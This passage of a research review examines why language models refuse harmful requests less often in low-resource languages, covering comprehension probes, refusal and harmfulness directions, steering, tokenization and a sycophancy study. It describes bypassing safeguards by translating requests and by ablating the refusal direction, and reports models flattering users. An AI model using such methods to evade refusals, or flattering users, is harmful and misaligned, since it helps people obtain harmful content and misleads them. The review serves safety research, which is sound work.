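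| Small | Without copyright | 68% → 71% | 64% → 54% |
| Small | All | 80% → 69% | 72% → 56% |
| Closed | Without copyright | 48% → 67% | 43% → 71% |
| Closed | All | 48% → 75% | 36% → 76% |

Without the copyright requests, the small models' harm stayed roughly level on requests they understood and fell by 10 points on those they misunderstood, as expected if a model is useless when it misunderstands a request. With all requests included, harm fell in both groups, so the "level" result depends on excluding the copyright requests. Excluding them is reasonable, since a "harmful" answer to one just reproduces the text of the page, but the evidence is weaker because the result depends on it.

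Misunderstanding can't explain why harm in the closed models rose on requests they understood. But harm rose even more on the requests they misunderstood, probably because of the English page. A model that can't understand an Igbo request still receives a page of directly harmful instructions in English, which it reads well, and it may just summarize them. An ordinary chat has no such page, so the same misunderstanding would more likely produce a useless answer. The study may therefore understate how much incomprehension reduces harm in other settings.

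The requests that a model understands may also be unusually easy, like the Hmong requests that GPT-4 processed. The tenth of Igbo requests that the small models understood, for example, may be short or full of English loanwords. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem when they kept only the partly translated prompts that preserved the original intent, because the share that passed varied with which parts they had translated.

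#### How reliable the labels are

The audit is automated, and no human checked its categories. Its "failed" group includes vague answers, which made up 7% to 29% of the small models' non-harmful answers outside English, depending on the language. Some of these could be evasive refusals rather than failures.

One native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi scored 400 answers for harm. Their scores matched GPT-4o's 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. No native speaker checked the harm labels in the four lower-resource languages, and the researchers couldn't find suitable people to check the translated requests. A second automatic judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched GPT-4o on 73% to 86% of the lower-resource answers and labeled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in every language. The levels of harm in these languages are therefore quite uncertain.

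The fetching rates don't depend on any judge, but they do depend on the translator. With a different translation model, the closed models' increase over English fell from 34 to 30 points in Igbo and from 4 to 1 in Hindi. The Igbo result is solid, but the Hindi one could be mostly due to the translation's wording.

A model that doesn't fetch isn't always refusing, either. In Lao and Haitian Creole, when the closed models replied without fetching, all of their non-empty replies were refusals. For the small models, the figures were 66% and 54%, and most of their other replies were deflections or misunderstandings.

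### Does better comprehension make models more harmful?

In Nawal and colleagues' data, the models that understood more also became more harmful outside English. Marx and Dunaiski found a similar pattern with the quality of the prompts. Conversations led by native speakers got harmful answers 76% of the time, compared with 60% for machine-translated prompts, and better translations were associated with more harm. Native speakers can also steer a conversation better, so clearer wording may not fully explain their higher rate.

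Better understanding doesn't have to lead to more harmful answers. On *TukaBench*'s African-language prompts, GPT-4o deflected 16% of the time and gave harmful answers 24% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.2 deflected 8% of the time and gave harmful answers 9% of the time. GPT-5.2 seems to understand more of the prompts and to refuse more of those it understands. These figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with native speakers on only 65% of answers, but the difference between the two models is large.

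There are exceptions within the same test. In Amharic, on prompts written for African settings, deflections fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while refusals rose from 37% to 54% and harmful answers from 13% to 18%. Better comprehension seems to have led mostly to more refusals, and partly to more harmful answers.

### Could a model grasp the task and miss the harm?

Someone who favors the comprehension explanation can reply that understanding comes in degrees, so a model that understands Igbo only partly might recognize the task but miss the word that makes it dangerous.

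The goal-recovery figures don't show whether the models recognized the harm. GPT-4o was told to count a summary as correct even if it was "softened, made safe, or reworded", so a model that missed the harm completely could still pass. The probe's harmful-or-safe labels are more useful. The closed models labeled 91% of the requests as harmful in English, 83% in Swahili and 76% in Igbo, so they did miss some of the harm.

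GPT-4.1's results in Swahili are hard to reconcile with the graded explanation. It labeled 98.6% of the Swahili requests as harmful, almost the same as in English (99.7%). Yet it fetched the page for 70% of them, compared with 46% in English, and 66% of the resulting answers were harmful, compared with 47% in English.

Claude Sonnet 4 in Igbo fits the graded explanation much better, since the share of requests it labeled harmful fell from 98.6% in English to 67.2%. Failing to recognize harm could explain a good part of the increase in harmful help, but not all of it. Multiplying the fetching rate by the harm rate shows that Sonnet 4 gave harmful help with about 61% of the Igbo requests, against 11% in English. It failed to label 33% of the Igbo requests as harmful. Even if it helped with every one of those, it must also have helped with about 28% of the requests despite labeling them harmful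 in the probe.

The probe may also overstate what a model notices while answering, because it instructs the model to act as a safety classifier, a strong hint to look for harm. Aziz and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring internal activity, which they found still separates harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages.

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) argue against the comprehension explanation in *SpeechJBB*, based on tests of nine models that take spoken input. The models answered 71% of harmless requests in a single language but 56% of those that mixed two European languages other than English, so they evidently understood the mixed requests less well. But harmful answers rose from 16% to 21% when the languages were mixed, and a loss of comprehension alone should have lowered them.

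That is evidence against total incomprehension but not against partial incomprehension, which another experiment in the same paper supports. Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted invented words around the dangerous terms and left every original word in place. Harmful answers rose from 18% to 25% at the highest density of invented words. They conclude that the models stopped recognizing the dangerous terms but still understood enough of the context to help.

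Models tend to refuse more often when a request is put partly or fully back into English. When *TukaBench* mixed English into its African-language prompts, deflections became less common, and the average rate of harmful answers fell by 1 to 8 points in all six models tested. Nawal and colleagues translated requests fully back into English before giving them to the closed models. Fetching fell from 73% to 50% for the Igbo requests and from 55% to 43% for the Swahili ones, compared with 39% for the English originals. Both results fit the idea that better comprehension improves refusal, but they fit mismatched generalization equally well, because developers have also done most of their safety training in English.

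A better test would keep the language fixed and change only how clear the harm is. Researchers could add a plain Igbo explanation of the dangerous word to each request. If refusals returned, the model had been missing the harm, but if it explained the word correctly and still helped, missing the harm was not the problem. The harmless requests should also be hard to tell from the harmful ones, because a model can tell a bomb recipe from a cake recipe while understanding very little of either. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of harm get worse in languages with fewer resources when the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones.

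## Do models fail to detect harm, or detect it and answer anyway?

A comprehension probe tells the model to look for harm, so researchers with access to a model's internals instead record its activity as it reads the request. Some find that models detect harm in low-resource languages but don't act on it, while others find that the internal signal of harm is weak or missing.

### How a direction measures harm

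For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5), and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions, averaged the list over each group at a given layer, and subtracted one average from the other:

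$$r = \frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{x \in D_H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_N|}\sum_{x \in D_N} h(x), \qquad v = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list for prompt $x$, and $D_H$ and $D_N$ are the harmful and harmless sets. Dividing by the length of $r$ leaves a pure direction, $v$. The harm score of a new prompt is how far its activity lies along that direction:

$$s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v$$

Researchers can also change the activity while the model runs. To remove the direction, they subtract the part of the activity that lies along it. To add it, they push the activity further along:

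$$\text{remove: } h \leftarrow h - (h^{\top}v)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{add: } h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

If the list had only two entries, with activity $(3, 4)$ and direction $(1, 0)$, the harm score would be 3. Removing the direction would leave $(0, 4)$, and adding it with $\lambda = 2$ would give $(5, 4)$.

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best switched refusal off and on with little other effect on the model. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction mostly disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

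In English, the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, so the subtraction that produces the refusal direction can't separate "this is harmful" from "a refusal is coming". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the two can be separated. In a task designed for the purpose, adding a harmfulness direction and adding a refusal direction had opposite effects on the reply. Prompts that score high but still get an answer are therefore especially informative, because a coming refusal can't explain their scores.

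### One direction in many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) machine-translated the same kind of prompts into 13 languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in all of them. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, pushing compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. So the last steps towards a refusal seem largely shared between languages.

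That makes it harder to see why the models comply so often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues think the reason is that harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English, which leaves a weaker signal for refusal. They measured the overlap with a silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher means better separated. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

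| Language | Harmful requests complied with | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. But Yoruba comes second, well ahead of German, even though Llama complies with more than 80% of harmful requests in Yoruba and hardly any in German. They attribute Yoruba's high score to its harmful prompts forming a tight cluster. That may be right, but then the separation score isn't a good measure of what goes wrong in Yoruba.

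Their evidence from individual prompts is better. The model's internal representations of harmful requests it answered lay between those of refused requests and harmless ones. When the researchers shifted the representations of refused requests by the average difference between answered and refused ones, the model answered 20% to 70% of them. The opposite shift made it refuse nearly all the requests it had answered. They note that they measured at the layer where refusal is triggered, which comes after the point where the model would identify harm. An overlap there could mean that the model never detected the harm, or that it did but the signal weakened before reaching that layer.

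### High harm scores without refusals

Aziz and colleagues tested whether models fail to detect harm or detect it and answer anyway. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, using the same cut-offs as Deng and colleagues. The low-resource group is Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers.

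| Share refused | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

They then computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages, at the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. In those languages, removing it cut refusals of harmful requests to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal.

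They then scored the prompts in the other 13 languages along the same direction and reported the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above chance. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its behavior showed no sign that it could tell them apart. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher, and a coming refusal can't have produced that difference because Qwen rarely refused either kind.

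The harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction, refusals returned in many cases, but low-resource languages needed more of it. The researchers conclude that the models often represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal.

#### Recalibrating with 32 examples

If the signal is present but too low, a small correction should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten directions drawn from the high-resource languages, then gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The system adds the harmfulness direction when the classifier flags a prompt as harmful and removes that direction otherwise. The model's weights stay the same.

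They compared this method with two earlier ones, using the same data for each. CAST also steers only when a prompt meets a condition, and AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt. The table gives selectivity, in percentage points, in the six low-resource languages. The first row and the per-model figures for CAST and AdaSteer are calculated from the published refusal rates.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
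|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Classifier, plus 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, plus 32 examples per class | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, plus 32 examples per class | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

CAST's score of 33.6 is about the same as the models' score with no intervention, shown in the first row. AdaSteer made the models much worse because it refused over half of the harmless requests. Recalibration therefore gains about 20 points over no intervention, which is substantial for 64 examples.

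For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain required no examples in the target language. For Llama, the classifier trained only on high-resource languages made results worse overall, so its scores don't carry over to other languages without adjustment.

#### The failures that remained

Aziz and colleagues also looked at the harmful requests that the models still didn't refuse. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of them and the system had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. Llama's were split about evenly between the two kinds. The title of their paper calls low-resource failures "action failures", and Qwen's remaining failures fit that description much better than Gemma's.

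Some of these non-refusals may not be safety failures, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. After the intervention, 52% of all harmful Amharic requests to Qwen were flagged by the classifier but still not refused. Some of those answers may be harmful, but others may just be broken Amharic.

The choice of judge also affects the measured refusal rate. People agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 answers, and most of its errors were answers it labeled as refusals but people did not. On the same Yoruba prompts, it counted 67% of Gemma's answers as refusals, while Wang and colleagues, who translated the answers into English and used a different judge, counted 57% as compliance. The choice of judge doesn't affect the harm scores, because they depend only on whether a prompt is harmful.

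### Languages where little transfers

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture. The researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless difference in each language, $r_\ell$, and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

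$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en}^{\top}\, r_\ell}{r_{en}^{\top}\, r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

In the three models with published figures (Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5), almost every result was below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Culturally adapted prompts gave similar results to literal ones.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal, partly because the literal and adapted prompts in each language differed from the harmless ones in very similar ways. This is weak evidence of understanding. The researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both, so anything that distinguishes the two harmful sets from the harmless set, including topic or phrasing, would make them look alike. Native speakers also found a lot of repetition, invented content and corrupted script in the models'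 answers, and the researchers acknowledge that heavy splitting of Amharic words may distort the measurements. However, Mistral wrote one coherent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, which is hard to explain by poor language skills.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, an October 2026 study of Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, falls between the two. It repeats Wang and colleagues' procedure on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

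| Language | Compliance, unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.07 |

Removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts reduced refusals in all three languages. In Bashkir and Tajik, this raised compliance only slightly in absolute terms because the model already complied with most requests, but it eliminated more than 80% of the remaining refusals. Removing directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts was much less effective. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9% and lowered it in Bashkir itself.

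This asymmetry might come partly from the procedure. To compute a direction, Wang and colleagues keep only the harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing. In a language where the model complies with about 90% of harmful prompts, this could leave too few to give a reliable average. They also found that the difference for Bashkir best matches the English difference at layers later than the one used for the test, while the difference for Tajik does so at earlier layers. Using a single fixed layer may therefore make the signal look weaker than it is.

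### Why the studies disagree

Differences in languages and models can't be the whole explanation, because Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both tested Amharic and Swahili, using Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of about the same size.

A language can have a small retained component and a high AUC, because the two measure different things. The retained component is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts in that language, divided by the same gap in English. The AUC depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts average 10 and 0 in English, and 3 and 2 in Twi. The retained component is then only 10%. But if Twi scores typically vary by just 0.25 around their averages, the AUC is about 0.998, so the signal is weak but still separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

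That can't explain the negative values. In Qwen 2.5, harmful prompts in both Amharic and Swahili scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones along Oppong and colleagues' English direction, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. The choice of layer doesn't explain the studies' different results for Qwen either, since Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 15. A direction averaged over ten languages may transfer better than one from English alone, but the prompts are probably a bigger factor.

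#### Easy and hard comparisons

Aziz and colleagues compared harmful instructions with ordinary ones from a general-purpose data set. The two kinds differ in much more than harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* used a similar pairing and found that prompt length alone could separate the groups with an AUC of 0.69. It then tested a probe trained only on English against harmless prompts worded to look dangerous. These are the AUCs for Qwen 2.5 7B:

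| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Dangerous-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed nearly the same drops. So the high AUCs in Aziz and colleagues' study don't establish that the models recognise harm in Amharic. The models might only be recognising what kind of text a prompt is.

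Poor translation could also explain the drop. To check this, the prompts were translated with a small model, then translated back and compared with the originals character by character. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well on this check, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. This suggests that overall translation quality doesn't explain the difference, but the check is less reassuring for these particular prompts. A prompt about killing a process may differ from one about killing a person by only a word or two, and a measure averaged over every character could easily miss the loss of one word.

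An English probe at a late layer might also fail because the model encodes harm differently in Amharic there, even if the information exists. The paper used the layer that worked best in English, which for the hard prompts was layer 23 of 28. Late layers tend to be more specific to a language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, a probe could identify a prompt's language with 40% accuracy in the middle of the network and 96% at the end.

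Probes trained separately in each language avoid that problem. Ifebi and colleagues trained them on harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure and length. The AUC was at least 0.85 in nearly all layers for languages down to their third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, but close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. This suggests that the models hold usable information about harm in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, but much less in those with the least training text, which would reconcile much of the evidence.

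I would be cautious about the Swahili result, though, because the harmless versions replace the dangerous phrases with innocent ones, so a probe could succeed by spotting dangerous words. Results for Swahili were poor on the prompts in *Hard Negatives*, which keep the alarming words but change what the request is for.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Researchers train a probe with labels that the model doesn't receive, so the probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To show that the information affects the model's behavior, they have to change it and see whether the behavior changes.

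Adding the harmfulness direction to every prompt cut compliance in Bashkir by more than half, which shows that a strong enough signal leads to refusal there. But the same change makes models refuse questions about yoga, so it doesn't show that they had detected any harm. Aziz and colleagues' intervention is selective, but largely because they use a classifier to select which prompts it applies to.

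The experiment on Sarvam-30B in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* is more convincing. It applied the same push along the harmfulness direction to closely matched harmful and harmless requests in five Indian languages. The model had originally answered the harmful requests, but after the push it refused 65% of them and only 4% of the harmless ones. A push of the same size in a random direction made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Since no classifier selected which prompts to push, the model must already have been processing the two groups differently, with the harmful requests closer to the point of refusal.

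The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 78% for the main figure. Sarvam was also built for these languages and does most of its reasoning in English, even when the request is in an Indian language. The result may not hold for a general-purpose model in Amharic.

#### Shared safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. They picked out units that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then linked units in neighboring layers that were active together or affected one another. They did this in English and nine other languages to find the links that each of the other nine shared with English.

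Languages that shared more of these pathways with English were safer. To test whether the pathways mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with its average on harmless prompts:

| Harmful answers on translated AdvBench prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.4% | 32.5% |
| Random pathways disabled | 31.2% | 32.3% |
| Pathways shared with English disabled | 52.7% | 91.7% |

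This is good evidence that refusal in other languages depends partly on mechanisms shared with English, which fits Wang and colleagues' results. It is weaker evidence about why refusal fails. Miao and colleagues identified the pathways from the model's activity while it was writing refusals, so they probably found the parts that carry out a refusal. Those parts would be inactive if the model didn't detect the harm, but also if it did and the signal didn't reach them. Miao and colleagues argue that poor understanding of the language isn't the cause, citing a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. But a model that knows a fact in a language may still fail to recognise a harmful request in it.

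### A weak signal or a threshold fitted to English?

A lower harm score in a low-resource language could mean either that the model's refusal threshold is too high for that language or that the model recognizes harm less well. Suppose that in English harmless requests score about 0 and harmful ones about 10, and safety training has taught the model to refuse anything above 5. In another language, harmless requests might score about −4 and harmful ones about 4. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but both score below 5, so the model answers the harmful requests too. A threshold of 0 for that language would fix the problem. But if harmless requests still score about 0 and harmful ones about 4, with so much variation that the groups overlap, no threshold would work well.

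Some of Aziz and colleagues' results support the threshold explanation. When they kept the direction fixed and used one or two examples of each kind in the target language to adjust only the threshold, classification often improved noticeably. The later test with 32 examples doesn't isolate the threshold as well, because those examples also helped train the classifier. In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language helped in the others almost as much as in that language itself, as expected if the scores had shifted by a similar amount in all of them. In Llama, they helped much less.

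Other results point to weaker recognition of harm. In Sarvam, the difference vector between harmful and harmless prompts was about 33% to 41% shorter in the Indian languages than in English, and a probe for harm was about 7 points less accurate. A badly placed threshold can't explain the near-chance AUCs for Amharic on hard prompts and for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

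Both problems probably occur, in proportions that vary with the language and the model. A poorly fitted threshold is the more likely explanation for the failures in Sarvam's Indian languages, and probably explains a good part of Gemma's failures. Weak recognition of harm seems at least as important for Amharic and Yoruba in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The threshold explanation is a form of mismatched generalization. The model has learned to represent harm in the language, but safety training set the threshold for refusal using mostly English prompts, which produce stronger signals. Training never adjusted that threshold for weaker signals. In the toy formula, the model has some recognition of harm, $h$, but the effect of that recognition on refusal, $g$, is too small in that language.

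Weaker recognition of harm could also result from mismatched generalization, or from the model not understanding the prompt. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comprehension probe on the same prompts, and none of these studies reports one.

### Do any of these results point to competing objectives?

The best candidate is the attention mechanism in Sarvam's last layer, which moves information between tokens. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that it pushes against refusal while other parts of the model push towards it. Halving its strength made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. The paper also found a similar component in a Qwen 3 model.

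This component could be the pull of instructions, but it could just as well be part of the general reluctance to refuse, $b$. The researchers measured it on prompts that the model refused, and they didn't show that it has a stronger effect in Indian languages than in English.

Qwen's remaining failures in Aziz and colleagues' study are also ambiguous. A model that keeps answering after researchers have strengthened its harm signal might have a strong tendency to comply, or it might be unable to write a clear refusal in Amharic.

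Refusals of harmless requests rose in all three models, from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. This counts against a stronger pull towards answering, which should have lowered them. Deflections may explain some of the rise, so Llama in Swahili is a better test, because it refused very few harmless requests. Llama refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 38.6% in Swahili. If a stronger pull had caused all of that drop, the toy formula predicts that refusals of harmless requests would have fallen from 0.4% in English to about 0.02% in Swahili. Llama refused 0.8% of them in Swahili, or 4 out of 500.

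These findings do not rule out competing objectives in other settings. Most of the test prompts in these studies were plain requests, without added instructions that make refusing harder, so little besides the request itself competed with refusal.

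## Does splitting words into more tokens weaken refusal?

A model may plausibly register harm only weakly in Amharic or Yoruba because the tokenizer splits words into fragments, and the model has to work out each word's meaning from them. But no published study seems to have changed only the tokenizer and then measured refusal, and tokenizers don't split words very much in some of the languages where refusal weakens most.

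### How a tokenizer divides text

The most common way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the".

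All languages share one vocabulary, so a language that is rare in the sample gets few merges and its words stay in pieces. The script also matters, because the standard encoding stores a basic Latin letter in one byte and a Gujarati letter in three. Gujarati therefore needs two merges to fit one letter into one token.

Most tokenizers also cut text into word-like chunks before merging, and a token usually can't cross a cut. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a cutting rule that breaks up words in scripts that write vowels as marks attached to consonants, as most Indian scripts do. The rule doesn't do this to text in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters. Collecting more text in the affected languages can't fix the problem, so heavy splitting is not always a sign of scarce data.

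OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives token counts for the same greeting in 20 languages. The company's older tokenizer split the 17-word English version into 27 tokens and the 16-word Gujarati version into 145, so fertility was about 1.6 tokens per word in English and about 9.1 in Gujarati. The newer tokenizer cut the counts to 24 and 33, which lowered Gujarati's fertility to about 2.1.

*The African Language Tax* (2026) compared 11 tokenizers on translations of the same text. One used 1.22 tokens per word for English and 2.29 for the median African language. For Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, most tokenizers used 6 to 10 tokens per word. Gemma 4's tokenizer, which has an unusually large vocabulary, used only 2.8. Zulu, Xhosa and Shona, which use the Latin alphabet, mostly needed 2 to 3.

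Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a crude way to compare languages, because one Zulu word often means what English needs several words to say, and Chinese is written without spaces between words. Chinese had the highest fertility of the languages in *Beyond Fertility* (2025), although it is a high-resource language.

### From fragments to a missed refusal

One proposed explanation is that refusal weakens when the tokenizer breaks a dangerous word into many pieces. Each piece also appeared in many unrelated words during training, so the model represents the whole word's meaning less precisely. Its internal signal of harm is then too weak to trigger refusal. On this account, splitting is one possible cause of poor comprehension and of the low harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

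The best evidence for the start of the chain comes from Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 small models using 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, the models had the same design, training data and token budget, so only the tokenizer differed. In each of 31 languages, changing the tokenizer affected how well a model predicted text more than random variation between training runs did. This effect was larger in languages with less training data. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made predictions worse in every language studied.

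But splitting words into fewer tokens doesn't always help. Giving lower-resource languages a larger share of that sample made predictions in them worse, possibly because the longer tokens this creates are rare, and a model can't learn much about a token that rarely appears in its training data.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared dates within a single language, which keeps the amount of training data constant. On time-zone questions in Hausa, accuracy was much lower for dates that the tokenizer split into more tokens (a correlation of −0.74). In English, the correlation was only −0.15. These results fit the idea that splitting lowers accuracy more in a language the model knows less well, though unusual date formats may also be harder for other reasons.

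The rest of the chain has less support. The closest test is by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They measured how the internal activity of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 differs between its normal assistant behavior and role-play in 31 languages. They call this difference the assistant axis. Under a role-play attack, the model clearly helped with 51% of harmful requests, and pushing its activity towards the assistant end of the axis reduced that to 23%.

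Languages with more tokens per character (higher fertility) had shorter axes that were less similar to the English one. These languages also tend to have less text on the web, so Yoo and colleagues put fertility and each language's share of Common Crawl into the same regression. Fertility then no longer predicted the length of the axis ($p = 0.54$), but it still predicted similarity to English about as strongly as web share did (coefficients of −0.43 and 0.49).

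Fertility may be a proxy for the amount of training data here. Developers usually train a tokenizer on text much like the model's own training data, so the number of tokens per Gujarati word could be a better estimate of how much Gujarati was in that data than Gujarati's share of the public web. The outcome measured is also the shape of a persona, which is only loosely related to refusal.

### Agreement with the user in 38 languages

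Shah and colleagues make the strongest claim for fragmentation, in their June 2026 study of sycophancy. They tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 33 topics, for a total of 1.13 million comparisons. Each prompt states an opinion and invites agreement. The models didn't write replies. Instead, the researchers took two fixed answers, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and scored how likely the model found each:

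$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\text{number of tokens in the answer}}$$

The score is the log-probability of the whole answer, averaged per token. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer scored higher. The "zero-shot" languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are almost absent from standard instruction tuning.

| Sycophancy rate | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 zero-shot languages |
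|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues report that sycophancy rose with fertility in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They say Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently. These two models were barely more sycophantic, if at all, in the low-resource group, where 11 of the 14 languages are South Asian, but they did much worse in the zero-shot group. The researchers call this causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary.

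The evidence isn't causal, because nobody varied the tokenizer by itself. A developer that designs a tokenizer for Indian languages probably also trains the model on more text in them. Shah and colleagues credit training data in their results section and vocabulary in their discussion, but their comparison can't separate the two. Their regression can't either, because it includes resource level, language family and script but not fertility. Adding family and script improved the fit substantially, but 13 of the 18 scripts belong to only one language in the sample, so the regression can fit those languages perfectly whatever the cause.

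Assamese would make a better test. It shares a script with Bengali, so a tokenizer built for Indian scripts probably splits both about equally, but models have much less Assamese to learn from. If Sarvam-M were as sycophantic in Assamese as in Lao, the amount of training data would matter more than the splitting.

The scoring also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the agreeing answer has a total log-probability of −40 over 20 tokens and the disagreeing one has −45 over 25. The averages per token are −2.0 and −1.8, so the disagreeing answer scores higher. If another tokenizer splits each answer into 80 tokens and the totals stay the same, the averages become −0.50 and −0.56, and the agreeing answer scores higher. The extra splitting raises the sycophancy rate even though the model's probability for each answer hasn't changed.

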